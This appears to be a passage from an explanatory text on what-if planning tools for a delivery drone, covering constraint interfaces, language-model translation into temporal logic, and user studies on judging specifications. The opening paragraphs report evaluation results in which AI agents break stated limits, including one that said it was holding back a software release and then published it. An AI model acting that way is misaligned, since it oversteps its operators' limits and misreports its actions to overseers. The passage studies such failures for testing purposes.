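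Too few runs can also miss violations. Ying and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and conditions five times. If an agent breaks a limit in 10% of runs, five runs will show no violation 59% of the time. With 25 runs, this falls to 7%.

When two versions of an instruction are compared, uncertainty in both rates affects the difference between them. If the rates have standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, calculated as for the drone's forecasts, the standard error of the difference is √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). In the first experiment, with the limits omitted and the dangerous tool available, urgency raised the overall rate of loss of control from 49% to 61%. For two of the models, the rise was 10 percentage points, with 30 runs at each level of urgency. The standard error of that difference is about 13 points, so chance alone could easily explain the rise.

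Reading the agent's messages cannot reliably replace counting results. In one run, an agent reported that it was holding back a software release and then published it on its next turn. Ying and colleagues found no sign in the agents' messages that a limit had dropped out of the context.

Tencent has published the code for FORGE-BENCH, but to test a different agent, an operator would have to simulate that agent's tools and specify which actions it may take. Some of this work is unnecessary if an enforced rule can replace the instruction. For the failed deployment, a rule could block the rollback tool until the person in charge approves, and it would still apply if a summary omitted the limit. But the instruction also told the agent to report the failed check, and blocking a tool call cannot make it do that, so the operator would still have to run the agent to see how often it does.

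## Designing the interface

Even when a what-if tool computes correctly, the operator can enter a question they did not mean to ask, misread the answer, or forget which conditions it depended on. Each step of a query, from stating the constraint to recording the choice, therefore needs its own safeguards.

Liu and colleagues based nine design recommendations on six tasks that people carry out with interactive optimisation software. All six also arise with the drone:

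| User task | Example |
|---|---|
| Set up parameters | Enter a flying time of 60 minutes |
| Refine the model | Add a rule about the order of tasks |
| Solve | Ask for a new plan |
| Evaluate and compare | Put the new plan beside the old one |
| Improve | Move a task by hand |
| Guide the solver | Lock one task and replan the rest |

Of 15 existing tools checked against the nine recommendations, all displayed their solutions and most displayed the constraints. Few offered side-by-side comparison or a history of earlier solutions, and none followed every recommendation.

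Suppose the photographs from task D are useless unless the drone has first taken calibration pictures in task C. The current plan is to do tasks A and D. The operator wants to know what happens if the drone may do D only after C.

### Stating the constraint

Tick boxes are the safest way to enter a constraint, because the operator can choose only constraints that the planner can process. However, someone has to think of each one beforehand. If "D only after C" is not on the list, the operator might tick both C and D instead. The planner would return C and D, worth 11, and the operator would never learn that A and B also satisfies the rule and is worth the same.

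When Liu and colleagues tested their tool for routing three electricians, one customer did not want a particular electrician. The tool could lock a customer to an electrician but could not exclude one. Most participants locked the customer to one of the other two, which needlessly ruled out the other acceptable one.

A form is a flexible way to enter constraints. The tool by Fouilhé and colleagues has sentence templates such as "load this package before that one into this truck", and the operator picks the packages and the truck from lists. The lists can leave out objects of the wrong type, which prevents meaningless constraints. *Constable*, an editor from the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, lets users build a constraint by replacing parts of a sentence. In one example, a field has a red border because the plan's lunar illumination is 0.737, which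 exceeds the limit of 0.3. The user can raise the limit to 0.8, or allow 0.8 only when the wind is strong.

When an operator relaxes a field's limit to 0.8, the field turns green even though the plan has not changed. An interface should therefore mark fields with relaxed limits, so that a colleague does not think the plan has improved.

*Behaviour modes* group several constraints under one name. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) simulates a mining robot that has to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order. In Safe mode it may enter only low-risk locations, and in Normal mode it may also enter medium-risk ones. In Risky mode it ignores the risk levels and the required order. In one scenario the robot needs 14 steps in Safe mode, 12 in Normal and 7 in Risky.

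The operator chooses a mode from a form and can schedule up to two changes during the plan. The interface shows an error message if a change has no time. Six people tried the interface and gave it 5 out of 5 for ease of changing modes, but 3.67 for the clarity of the error messages. The study did not test whether they knew which constraints each mode relaxed. Switching from Normal to Risky saves five steps, but the operator cannot tell how many come from entering high-risk locations and how many from ignoring the order. Listing the constraints that a mode changes, with a separate switch for each, would let the operator find out.

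Users can express the widest range of constraints in ordinary language. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users type a constraint for a plan written by a language model and label it hard or soft. A model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events, tests the hard constraints, and a second language model judges the soft ones. The researchers chose two labels because numeric strictness weights had confused users in earlier studies. They report that the labels made the system seem more useful without making it harder to use. But the model checker can only test a formula, so a language model first has to translate the user's sentence into one.

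### From a sentence to a formal query

Fouilhé and colleagues divide the language work among four components, all of which use the model GPT-4.1-mini:

1. The *question suggester* offers one to three questions as buttons.
2. The *question translator* identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns. It would turn "Do I have the time to buy shoes" into a "can" question about the goal of shopping.
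3. The *goal translator* writes a formula for any goal the tool does not already know. "Never bring kids shopping" becomes □¬at(kid, store), where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not".
4. The *explanation translator* puts the computed answer into ordinary language, and selects or summarises if there is too much to show.

Between the third and fourth steps, a conventional solver computes the conflicts and corrections, so a language model cannot invent an answer about which goals are compatible. Errors can still occur in translating the question or the answer.

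The researchers reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions from a 131-person experiment and found that the question translator had correctly identified both the type and the goals in 91. Most failures were routing errors. In some cases, the translator prompted the user for an unnecessary clarification, which only wastes time. In others, it treated a new question as a follow-up and sent it straight to the explanation translator, so the reply was not based on a new calculation.

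The translator may be less than 91% accurate on questions that people word themselves. Participants picked 61.7% of their questions from suggestions written by a language model. If the sample had the same mix and all nine errors occurred in the other 38 questions, accuracy on those would be 76%.

The figure also doesn't cover two steps of the pipeline. The researchers switched off the goal translator so that all participants would work on the same task, and they did not measure whether the explanation translator's summaries were correct. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of how reliably the tool translates a new constraint, which is the step the drone operator needs.

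### Why a mistranslated constraint is hard to notice

If the operator types "C before D", a translator could reasonably choose any of three meanings:

| Meaning | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| If the drone does both, C comes first | A, D | 12 |
| The drone may do D only after C | A, B or C, D | 11 |
| The drone must do C, and may do D only afterwards | C, D | 11 |

The operator means the second formula. With the first, the planner keeps the plan of A and D, and the interface reports that the plan satisfies the constraint. The operator would conclude that the rule doesn't affect the plan and send the drone to take useless photographs. Checking the plan again would not help, because the planner, the plan validator and the conflict finder all use the same wrong formula.

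*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) identifies 137 errors in a set of incorrect formulas and sorts them into nine types. Only two of the errors were syntax errors, which a computer can detect automatically. In 32 cases the formula lacked part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

Some errors come from small words. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which tests 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, describes a navigation rule that should apply *unless* certain conditions occur. GPT-4o treated "unless" as "not" and lost the meaning "until this happens". *ReasonSTL* (2026) reports a formula that had the right parts but placed a condition outside the "always" it belonged under. For the drone, an error of this type could turn "whenever the battery is low,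 return to base" into "if the battery is low at take-off, return to base". A drone that takes off fully charged would satisfy the second rule even if it kept flying after its battery ran low.

The usual safeguard is to translate the formula back into ordinary language before using it. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, the user asks to deliver package 2 before package 0. The tool restates this as a requirement that package 0 not reach Lopez's house until package 2 has reached Jones's, which also shows the destinations it assumed. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) proposes producing the sentence from the formula's structure, so that people who cannot read the formula can still check its meaning.

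*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) automates the comparison. A language model translates the formula back into English, and a judge model scores how well the result matches the original sentence in logic, timing and overall meaning. This could catch a dropped condition or a wrong number. It would help less when the original sentence is ambiguous, because "if the drone does both, C comes first" is a fair paraphrase of "C before D". Only the operator can tell that this reading is wrong, and even they may miss it. The error would be more obvious if the tool showed an example flight with D and without C, which the rule still allows, and asked whether that is intended.

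### How suggested questions steer exploration

Fouilhé and colleagues added suggested questions because participants in a pilot study struggled to think of their own and asked only a narrow range. In the main experiment, one frequent suggestion was "Can I enforce any other goals while keeping the current goals enforced?" Participants asked far more "can" questions than any other type, and the researchers think this suggestion may be the reason.

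The suggestion is useful, but it leads people to add goals to the plan they already have. If the drone's plan is A and C, worth 9, and the rule about C and D does not apply, the answer is no. An operator who stops there misses the plan of A and D, worth 12. The tool could reduce this risk by following every "no" with a question about what the operator would have to give up.

### Seeing what changed

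Liu and colleagues recommend showing constraints with the solution, so that users do not judge a plan by its score alone. In their routing tool, a grey bar marks the hours when a customer is available and a coloured bar marks the visit. If the coloured bar extends past the grey one, the visit runs too late. A similar display for the drone would show that A and D fill all 50 minutes, while C and D leave five unused.

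Participants also wanted to see what had changed when the solver revised a route. One suggested an animation so that there would be less to remember. Without such help, an operator may notice that the drone now does C but miss that it no longer does A.

In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) tested whether pictures make explanations easier to understand. They recruited 200 people online and gave them a delivery problem with trucks, aeroplanes and one package. Each person first learned a faulty version of the problem. Half were told that aeroplanes could fly between any two locations, when they could fly only between hubs, and the other half were given the wrong starting location for the package. After making a plan, participants received an explanation of the error, answered seven questions about it and tried to correct their plan. One group read the explanation as text, while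 the other also saw a map and a diagram of the actions, with the faulty steps highlighted.

The researchers excluded 30 people who could not make a valid first plan and one who failed the attention checks.

| Measure | Visual display (86 people) | Text only (83 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.02 |
| People who corrected their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
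| Average time to correct it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |

Only the difference in comprehension was statistically significant. Even that result needs caution, because the paper reports a sample of 193 for this test although the two groups contain 169 people. The visual group had also used the visual display to make their first plan, so they may have understood the problem better before they saw any explanation. The study supports adding pictures to text, but it does not show that pictures lead to better plans.

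The right amount of detail depends on the user. Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, interviewed four experts on software that routes many robots at once and surveyed ten more. Managers might only want to know how a decision affects overall performance, whereas engineers need to know which settings they can change. The experts also pointed out that one question can have many correct answers. If the operator asks why the drone no longer does A and D, the tool could show that D now requires C, or that A, C and D together take 65 minutes. The first answer draws attention to the new rule and the second to the battery. Showing both helps the operator consider both constraints before relaxing either.

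### Comparing options and locking parts of a plan

An operator who likes most of a plan should be able to edit the rest directly. In the routing tool, users can drag a customer from one electrician to another and immediately see the new distance and any violations. All ten participants did this in every scenario. In the first scenario, nobody found the best solution by hand, but everyone did once they could also run the solver.

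Locks let the operator keep the satisfactory parts of a plan while the solver changes the others, but users can misjudge what a lock covers. In the routing tool, a lock fixed which electrician visited a customer but not when. In one scenario a truck broke down, and participants had to reassign its remaining customers without changing the visits already made. Some locked all 12 customers before running the solver again. This worked for one of them, but the others got no solution because their constraints conflicted. Participants asked for a lock that would also fix the order of visits, and another for a whole truck.

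A lock on task D could likewise mean that the drone must do D, or that it must do D at the same time as before. The interface should show which meaning applies. It should also list the active locks beside each answer, particularly in a tool like that of Fouilhé and colleagues, where a locked goal applies to every later step. Otherwise an operator may forget a lock and attribute its effects to the newest constraint.

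Liu and colleagues also expected users to collect good solutions in a gallery and compare them. All ten participants found it useful to see two solutions side by side, but most worked on improving one solution at a time. Only one saved anything to the gallery, and participants rated it 3 out of 5 on average. Several blamed the time limits, and some found the problems too simple to need a gallery. For the drone, the tool could automatically show two plans side by side whenever they tie, as the plan "A and B" does with the plan "C and D", so that the operator doesn't mistake the planner's arbitrary choice for the only good one.

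### Waiting times and uncertain answers

Slow answers discourage exploration. Glaze and Inclezan's mining robot took less than three seconds to plan in one typical scenario, but up to 16 seconds on a second test problem with one change of mode. Fouilhé and colleagues avoided the wait in their experiment by computing every conflict and correction in advance. Outside the experiment, their tool computes explanations on request and reuses earlier results where it can.

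During a longer wait, users need to know that the program is still running. Most participants in the routing study thought a spinning wheel was enough, though one wanted a progress bar for slower problems. However, Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which information about the solving process made people trust the solver too much, while letting them edit solutions led to more appropriate trust.

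If the planner returns no plan, the interface should show whether it proved that none exists or ran out of time. The interface should report a forecast as "0 of 100 simulated flights" rather than "0%", because the count shows how few flights were simulated. The operator should also be able to see where the inputs came from. In Constable, a menu beside each value opens a window that lists the data used, any outside sources and the assumptions. For the drone, such a window could show that the forecast treats the durations of A and D as independent, which an operator who expects a headwind would want to know.

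### Recording the choice and the gaps

All ten participants in the routing study considered it essential to be able to return to earlier solutions. The tool saved each solution automatically and displayed it as a bar whose height showed the distance travelled, with an arc linking it to the solution it came from. Nobody used the option to rename solutions in the gallery, so a tool should not rely on operators to write their own notes.

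For the drone, the automatic record should contain the operator's sentence, the formula, the translation back into ordinary language, the plan, the version of the planning model and the planner's time limit. A colleague could then discover a mistranslation later, or notice that the tests used an outdated flying time.

A history lists what the operator tried, but gaps are easier to see on a grid. ISI shows around a hundred alternative plans in this way, with different starting times and equipment. Position shows the choices, and colour shows how well each plan satisfies the constraints. The same idea can show what the operator has not tested, provided that untested cells stay visibly empty. Suppose the operator adopts the rule "D only after C" and then tries several reserves:

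| Reserve in minutes | Expected durations | Every task takes 20% longer | Cold battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | Not tested |
| 5 | 11 | Not tested | Not tested |

The two empty cells in the second column would contain 9 and 11, so the reserve matters when tasks run long. From the first column alone, it seems to make no difference, since the best plan there is worth 11 at every reserve. An operator who sees the gaps can run the missing tests before choosing a reserve. The grid shows gaps only for conditions that someone has listed, so a hazard nobody thought of would not appear even as an empty column.

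## What experiments show about users' understanding

A clear interface makes it easier to enter a constraint and read the answer, but an operator can still misunderstand what the constraint does. Researchers have tested users' understanding in three ways, and people who do well on one kind of test may do badly on another.

### Choice, prediction and confidence

A test of *choice* measures whether people choose better goals or constraints with a tool than without it. For the drone, a researcher could tell participants what each task is worth and see how close they come to the best value of 12. A test of *prediction* measures whether people can tell what a constraint set allows. Participants might be asked whether the drone can do both B and D, or whether every allowed flight stays out of a forbidden area. A test of *confidence* measures whether people are more confident in their right answers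 than in their wrong ones.

A participant can choose well without predicting well. They could try pairs of tasks at random, let the planner reject any that don't fit, and keep the best of the rest. With only six pairs, this soon leads to A and D, but the participant might have no idea why B and D failed, or that a 5-minute reserve would make them the best pair. An operator needs to predict as well as choose, because a constraint set stays in force on days that nobody has planned yet. Confidence also matters, because people tend to stop checking once they feel sure.

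### Choices with and without explanations

In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler and colleagues tested whether people choose better when they can find out which goals conflict. They paid participants on Prolific, an online recruitment platform, to solve three planning problems: driving a family to its afternoon activities, delivering packages with limited fuel, and operating a Mars rover. Each problem had 40 participants, only half of whom could ask why a plan left out a goal and learn what they would have to give up to include it.

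Every goal had a fixed value, which was given to the participants but not to the planner. Participants earned a bonus of £1.50 for reaching 60% of the highest possible total, rising to £2.50 for reaching all of it. Both groups could select goals, run the planner and compare the results as often as they liked. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of explaining conflicts beyond that of replanning alone.

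The explanations helped most in the family problem. In the delivery problem, the group with explanations had the higher mean and median score only after about 12 minutes. In the rover problem, that group led only for the first 21 minutes, and after half an hour both groups had reached about 80% of the best score. The researchers plotted the average scores with 95% confidence bands but reported no significance test for the difference.

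The gain was clearest in the family errands problem, perhaps because errands are familiar to most people. Eifler and colleagues suspect that difficulty mattered more. In the delivery problem, people without explanations reached 60% of the best score within six minutes, which left less room for improvement, while the rover problem may have been too hard even with help. The three problems differ in several ways, so it is unclear from these results which reason is right.

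The selection of participants may exaggerate the benefit. The researchers excluded 11 people from the explanation group for never asking a question, nine in the delivery problem and two in the rover problem. They could not apply this rule to the other group, whose members had no way to ask questions. They excluded only two people from that group, for not completing the study properly.

People who ignore the explanations may be less motivated, or may find the tool too complicated. Removing them from the analysis would then raise the group's average even if the explanations did nothing. Suppose that, in the delivery problem, the 20 people who asked questions averaged 80% of the best score and the nine who didn't averaged 60%. All 29 together would average 74%. If the group without explanations also averaged 74%, dropping the nine would make the explanations appear to add six points. If the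 nine were instead capable people who needed no help, dropping them would bias the result against the explanations.

The researchers excluded nobody from the family problem, where the gain was clearest. But 14 of the 20 people in its explanation group had already taken part in the delivery problem, so the earlier exclusions also affected who was in this group. Comparing everyone originally assigned to each group would avoid this bias and show whether *offering* explanations helps, which is what a team deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to know.

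The researchers invited people back, so only 73 individuals filled the 120 places and the three results are not independent. In the rover problem, returning participants did better than newcomers in both groups, and explanations helped them more than they helped newcomers. The explanation group had seven returning participants and the other group had ten, so the overall figures may understate the benefit of explanations. People who choose to return may also be more able or more interested, so practice with the tool is only one possible reason for their better scores.

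In their comments, three participants were unsure whether achieving one goal in a conflict meant giving up one of the others or all of them. The researchers say it means giving up all of them, but giving up any one of the others is enough.

The other gap in users' understanding was the rules of the problem. Thirteen people who received no explanations said they would have liked to ask about the rules, for example whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. This was the most common request, ahead of asking which goals conflict. Someone who is wrong about what a truck can do will misjudge many plans, even if the tool explains conflicts well.

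### A language model or fixed templates

Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of explaining conflicts using a larger version of the family problem. One group asked questions in ordinary language through the language-model interface described earlier. The other picked questions from a fixed list and got templated answers. Participants had 15 minutes to choose among 19 activities, and the best possible total value was 27.

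| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Mean of each participant's best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Mean number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The 0.3-point difference in scores is not statistically significant. Individual scores had standard deviations of 4.3 and 4.4, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.8. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.8. The language model may help a little on this task, but a large gain is unlikely.

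Participants nevertheless gave the language-model interface higher average ratings on every question in the final survey. The differences were significant for the two questions about how helpful the explanations were. Convenience may be one reason, since a single question such as "Can I enforce more goals?" could trigger a separate check for each remaining goal. The 11.4 questions were therefore equivalent to about 42 separate ones. These ratings are poor evidence that the interface improves users' decisions, though people are more likely to keep using a tool they find helpful.

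Only 19 of the 131 participants found the best solution, which leaves out a drink with friends even though no activity is worth more. In the study by Eifler and colleagues, people commonly started with the most valuable goals and then added others. On the larger problem, that strategy would commit them early to a goal that the best solution leaves out. To notice this, they would have to see how many smaller goals that goal rules out in total.

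Among people who used the language model, those who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. Among those who used templates, the correlation was −0.16 and not significant. Eifler and colleagues had found correlations of 0.30 to 0.33 in their three problems, also not significant with 20 people in each. Even the clear correlation with the language model does not show that asking questions improves scores, because a motivated person may both ask more and work harder at the problem.

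Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations because they took the earlier study as evidence that explanations help. They also excluded anyone who never used the explanations. This rule applied to both groups, so it is less likely to favour one of them, but the results describe only people willing to use such a feature. Participants saw which goals each plan achieved but not the plan itself, so their scores measure how well they combined goals and do not show whether they could have spotted a problem in a schedule.

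Krarup and colleagues' second study was more qualitative: they observed people using their tool. They conclude that the process lets people explore explanations usefully. Each person asked about five questions, which suggests they were willing to go beyond the first answer. To measure how much a tool adds to users' understanding, researchers would also need to compare users with people who don't have the tool, or test what users can predict afterwards.

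### Predicting what a constraint set allows

An operator who approves a constraint set has to judge every plan it allows, including plans that nobody has looked at. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this skill using signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating when conditions on measured quantities must hold. Many researchers recommend such languages partly because people can supposedly understand them. Siu and his co-authors found that none of the 25 papers they examined that made this claim had tested it on people outside the research team.

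They showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red team, whose players never moved. A formal specification limited what the blue team could do. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

- every plan that satisfies the specification wins
- no plan can satisfy it
- some plan satisfies it but loses

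A similar question for the drone shows why this is difficult. Suppose the drone must return to base within 60 minutes without ever entering a forbidden area, and someone writes this rule:

*always from minute 0 to minute 50: outside the area; and at some time from minute 0 to minute 60: at base.*

The rule allows a flight that stays out of the area and returns in time, but it also allows one that crosses the area at minute 55. A reader who imagines only the first flight, which is easy to picture, will approve a faulty constraint.

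Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average. Guessing evenly among the three answers would have scored 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "every plan wins" each time would have scored about 50%. The average was low partly because a rejection for the wrong reason counted as an error, even though in practice it would still have kept a faulty specification out of use.

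Participants were right far more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan. This habit is especially harmful before deployment, when the main purpose of checking is to find constraint sets that should not be used.

The notation does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. Longer or more deeply nested specifications did not lead to significantly more errors either, though all were short compared with the rules a real robot would need.

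### Asking people to show their work

If people approve a specification after imagining one good plan, making them look for others might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, using a similar game. A robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps while keeping its distance from stationary opponents. The specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols. Participants judged ten of them as valid or invalid, so random guessing would get 50% right on average.

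A control group answered directly, while the other two groups first had to draw example routes. They could call a specification valid only after drawing three routes that satisfied it and won, or invalid after drawing one that satisfied it and lost. In one of these two groups, a program checked that each route satisfied the specification.

| Condition | People analysed | Accuracy | Mean time in minutes |
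|---|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 13 | 62% | 20 |
| Routes required, no feedback | 15 | 66% | 36 |
| Routes required, with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 |

Average accuracy was 65%. This is not directly comparable to the 45% in the earlier experiment, because people chose between two answers instead of three and did different tasks. All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took, without a clear benefit.

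A moderate benefit remains possible. The group with feedback scored five points higher than the control group, with a standard error of about 5.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of around 16 points. Hurley and colleagues also tested only one session, whereas much of the research that finds strong benefits from this teaching method covers a semester or more. They excluded eight people who had given up, four of them from the control group, so the reported accuracy is probably higher than it would have been for all participants.

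The routes people drew help explain the result. Without feedback, 34% of them violated the specification, so people were often reasoning from examples it did not allow. Correct examples could also mislead: when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were *more* likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. Someone can draw three routes that satisfy a specification and win, and still miss a fourth that satisfies it and loses. For the drone's faulty rule, someone could draw three safe flights that are home by minute 40 and feel that they had checked the rule carefully.

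One participant had the better strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If even such a robot could not be caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. A person using this strategy looks for a bad plan, whereas the experiment let people approve a specification after finding only good ones.

The bias towards approval did not clearly recur in Hurley and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. That experiment had about 430 answers, compared with 1,860 in the one that found the bias, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also had to give a losing route for one answer and three winning routes for the other, which may have changed how they approached the task. The tendency to approve faulty constraints therefore has strong support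 from one experiment but still needs to be replicated under the same conditions.

### Misreading and miswriting temporal logic

Some errors occur because people misunderstand what a formula means, even before they think about plans. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study this after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, a related language that describes sequences of steps. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

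One study tested people's understanding of a formal logic in four rounds over two years. Three rounds tested students in an applied logic course, with 90 in the first, 57 in the second and 11 in the last. The 11 students in the last round explained their reasoning aloud. The other round tested 29 researchers who already knew the logic, 22 of whom worked at least partly on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. From the second round on, they also judged whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula.

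The researchers made errors similar to the students'. Translating English into formulas caused the most errors in the study, and this is the direction that matters when somebody enters a new constraint.

According to a summary by Siu and colleagues, "until" was one of the words that caused trouble. Suppose an operator wants the drone to stay out of an area until someone gives permission. If permission never comes, a drone that stays out has obeyed the instruction in the ordinary English sense. But in linear temporal logic, "x until y" also requires y to happen eventually. A planner given that formula would reject every plan in which permission never comes, including safe ones. The operator might then conclude that the area restriction makes the mission impossible.

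People did better at judging single sequences. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found that correct judgements significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except a round in which participants had to recognise sequences that violated the formula. In their own experiment, too, people found it harder to recognise a failure than a success. The better results on single sequences suggest that checking one plan against a rule is easier than working out everything the rule allows.

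### Confidence when right and when wrong

The experiments give operators little reason to rely on their own confidence when deciding which answers to recheck. Siu and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. On average, participants were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A team that rechecked only the constraints its members felt unsure about would do little better than if it chose them at random.

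Expertise increased confidence more reliably than it improved judgement. Thirteen of the 62 participants were familiar with formal methods, and familiarity correlated modestly with higher scores (0.28). These 13 were very confident in general, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

Hurley and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in any of their three groups. The group that drew routes without feedback came closest to a significant difference, with more confidence in right answers. People with more experience in science or engineering were more confident, and the correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32).

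Explanations of conflicts between goals do not clearly change how confident people feel. Eifler and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that they knew which goals could be achieved together. Those who had explanations were only slightly more confident than those who did not. The study did not test this knowledge, so it cannot show whether either group's confidence was justified.

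A stricter test would have operators state their confidence as a percentage. If an operator is 80% sure of each of 50 answers, about 40 should be right. A scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident" can show only whether confidence rises with accuracy, because nobody has defined how often a "confident" answer should be correct.

### How far the results apply to trained operators

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public who worked on an invented problem for about an hour or less. Trained operators differ from them in several ways, not all of which favour the operators.

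Experience probably helps people understand formal specifications. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and others with computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than type of training did. But they still sometimes replaced logical reasoning with habits from everyday language, especially when a formula referred to familiar things. In another study of Z, by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course were better at recognising symbols (89% correct) than at answering questions about logical implications (79%).

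Operators also know their own system. In the experiment by Eifler and colleagues, people without explanations most often wanted to ask about the rules of the problem, most of which a trained operator would already know. Krarup and colleagues report that users on a project that automated drilling at first asked mainly general questions, to check that they understood the planning model. Once they trusted it, they asked more about particular actions and alternatives. Fouilhé and colleagues expect experts to ask more complex questions than lay people, and therefore to gain more from a conversational interface, but have not tested this.

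Eifler and colleagues deliberately kept their test problems small enough for people to solve in under an hour, and avoided complicated conditions on the order of events. Real problems are harder, and an operator may also have to consider faults, changing weather and several vehicles at once. Familiarity with a smaller or simpler system could then make the operator overconfident about a new one.

Operators may also have different expectations from the participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment, where half of the specifications were faulty. An operator whose colleagues write constraints carefully may rarely see a faulty one. Suppose that 5 out of 100 constraint sets are faulty, and the operator approves 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. The operator is then correct almost 88% of the time, but three of the five faulty sets go into use. An experiment with operators should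 therefore report how many faulty constraint sets the operators approve, as well as their overall accuracy.

Operators might be more careful than experiment participants because their mistakes have worse consequences. Participants in the first STL experiment earned 67 cents for each correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, while an operator could lose a vehicle or a job. Siu and colleagues note this difference and decline to treat their figures as estimates of how people would perform with real robots.

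Studies of professionals do not provide the missing evidence. The trials of Crosscheck with Perseverance's science planners produced no published success rates, and the 29 researchers who took the temporal logic test were not operating a system or choosing its constraints.

An experiment with operators would need about 35 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement, if their scores vary as much as those in the study by Hurley and colleagues (a standard deviation of 15 points). Recruiting that many is difficult for a rover mission, but more realistic among people who supervise delivery drones or warehouse robots. Having each person judge some constraint sets with the tool and others without it could reduce the number needed.

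### When users never see a formula

Developers of what-if tools can reasonably reply to the STL experiments that their users do not need to read formulas. An operator can tick a goal, move a limit or type a sentence, and then see a plan or a list of conflicts. Eifler and colleagues gave participants goals and explanations in ordinary language, and in at least one problem people clearly chose better with them.

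Replacing formulas with words is not enough to make constraints easy to check. In the first STL experiment, people who read English text did not do significantly better than people who read formulas. In the second, everyone read a version in words, and average accuracy was only 65%. Participants had to work out whether any allowed plan could fail, which is hard in any notation.

A what-if tool can take over that work. For the drone's faulty rule, an operator could ask the planner for a flight that satisfies the rule but enters the forbidden area. The planner would return one that crosses the area between minutes 50 and 60, making the fault obvious. If the planner instead proved that no such flight exists, the operator would know that the rule keeps the drone out of the area, at least in the model. Neither STL experiment gave people this kind of help. In the study by Hurley and colleagues,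 participants got feedback only on routes they had already thought of.

A what-if tool can therefore expose a faulty rule if users ask for an unsafe flight. Someone who asks only for a flight that returns safely will get one, and may approve the rule with more confidence. The participants who drew three winning routes for an invalid specification made much the same mistake by hand.

Developers could test this by repeating the capture-the-flag experiment with a what-if tool. One group would judge constraint sets from a plain English description alone, and the other would also have the tool. The researchers would need to keep everyone in the analysis, including people who never use the tool, and record both the queries and people's confidence in each answer as a percentage. A clear fall in the number of faulty constraint sets that people approve, without a similar rise in the number of sound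 ones they reject, would strongly support the reply.

A second round without the tool, from a different starting position, could then show how much people had learned. If they did well only with the tool, it would still be useful for checking constraints, but the operator would have to rerun it whenever conditions changed.

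## Why exploration misses rare cases

One well-chosen query exposes the drone's faulty rule, because the planning model includes the forbidden area and the rule allows a flight through it on any day. A danger that arises on only a few days is much harder to find. Suppose a headwind on 1 flight in 200 makes every task take 20% longer. The drone has 60 minutes of charge and cannot change its plan after take-off, so it crashes if the flight takes longer than that.

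| Reserve in minutes | Best plan | Value | Minutes without wind | Minutes with the headwind | Outcome with the headwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A, D | 12 | 50 | 60 | Lands with an empty battery |
| 5 | B, D | 13 | 55 | 66 | Crashes |
| 0 | A, B, C | 15 | 60 | 72 | Crashes |

The 10-minute reserve is only just enough. A tool that doesn't simulate wind shows only the first four columns, where shrinking the reserve seems to have benefits and no drawbacks, as it did in the calculation of what is lost by keeping the reserve. Exploration can miss the crashes in five main ways, and running more trials reliably helps with only one of them.

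### Too few trials

Suppose the tool does include the headwind, at the correct frequency, and the operator simulates 100 flights with a 5-minute reserve. Each flight has a 99.5% chance of avoiding the headwind, so the chance that all 100 avoid it is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The operator will probably see no crashes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the operator needs 598 runs, the smallest *n* for which 0.995ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

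The standard error used earlier for forecasts gives no warning here, because it is also zero when the observed crash rate is zero, as if the estimate were exact. Statisticians use the *rule of three* instead. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

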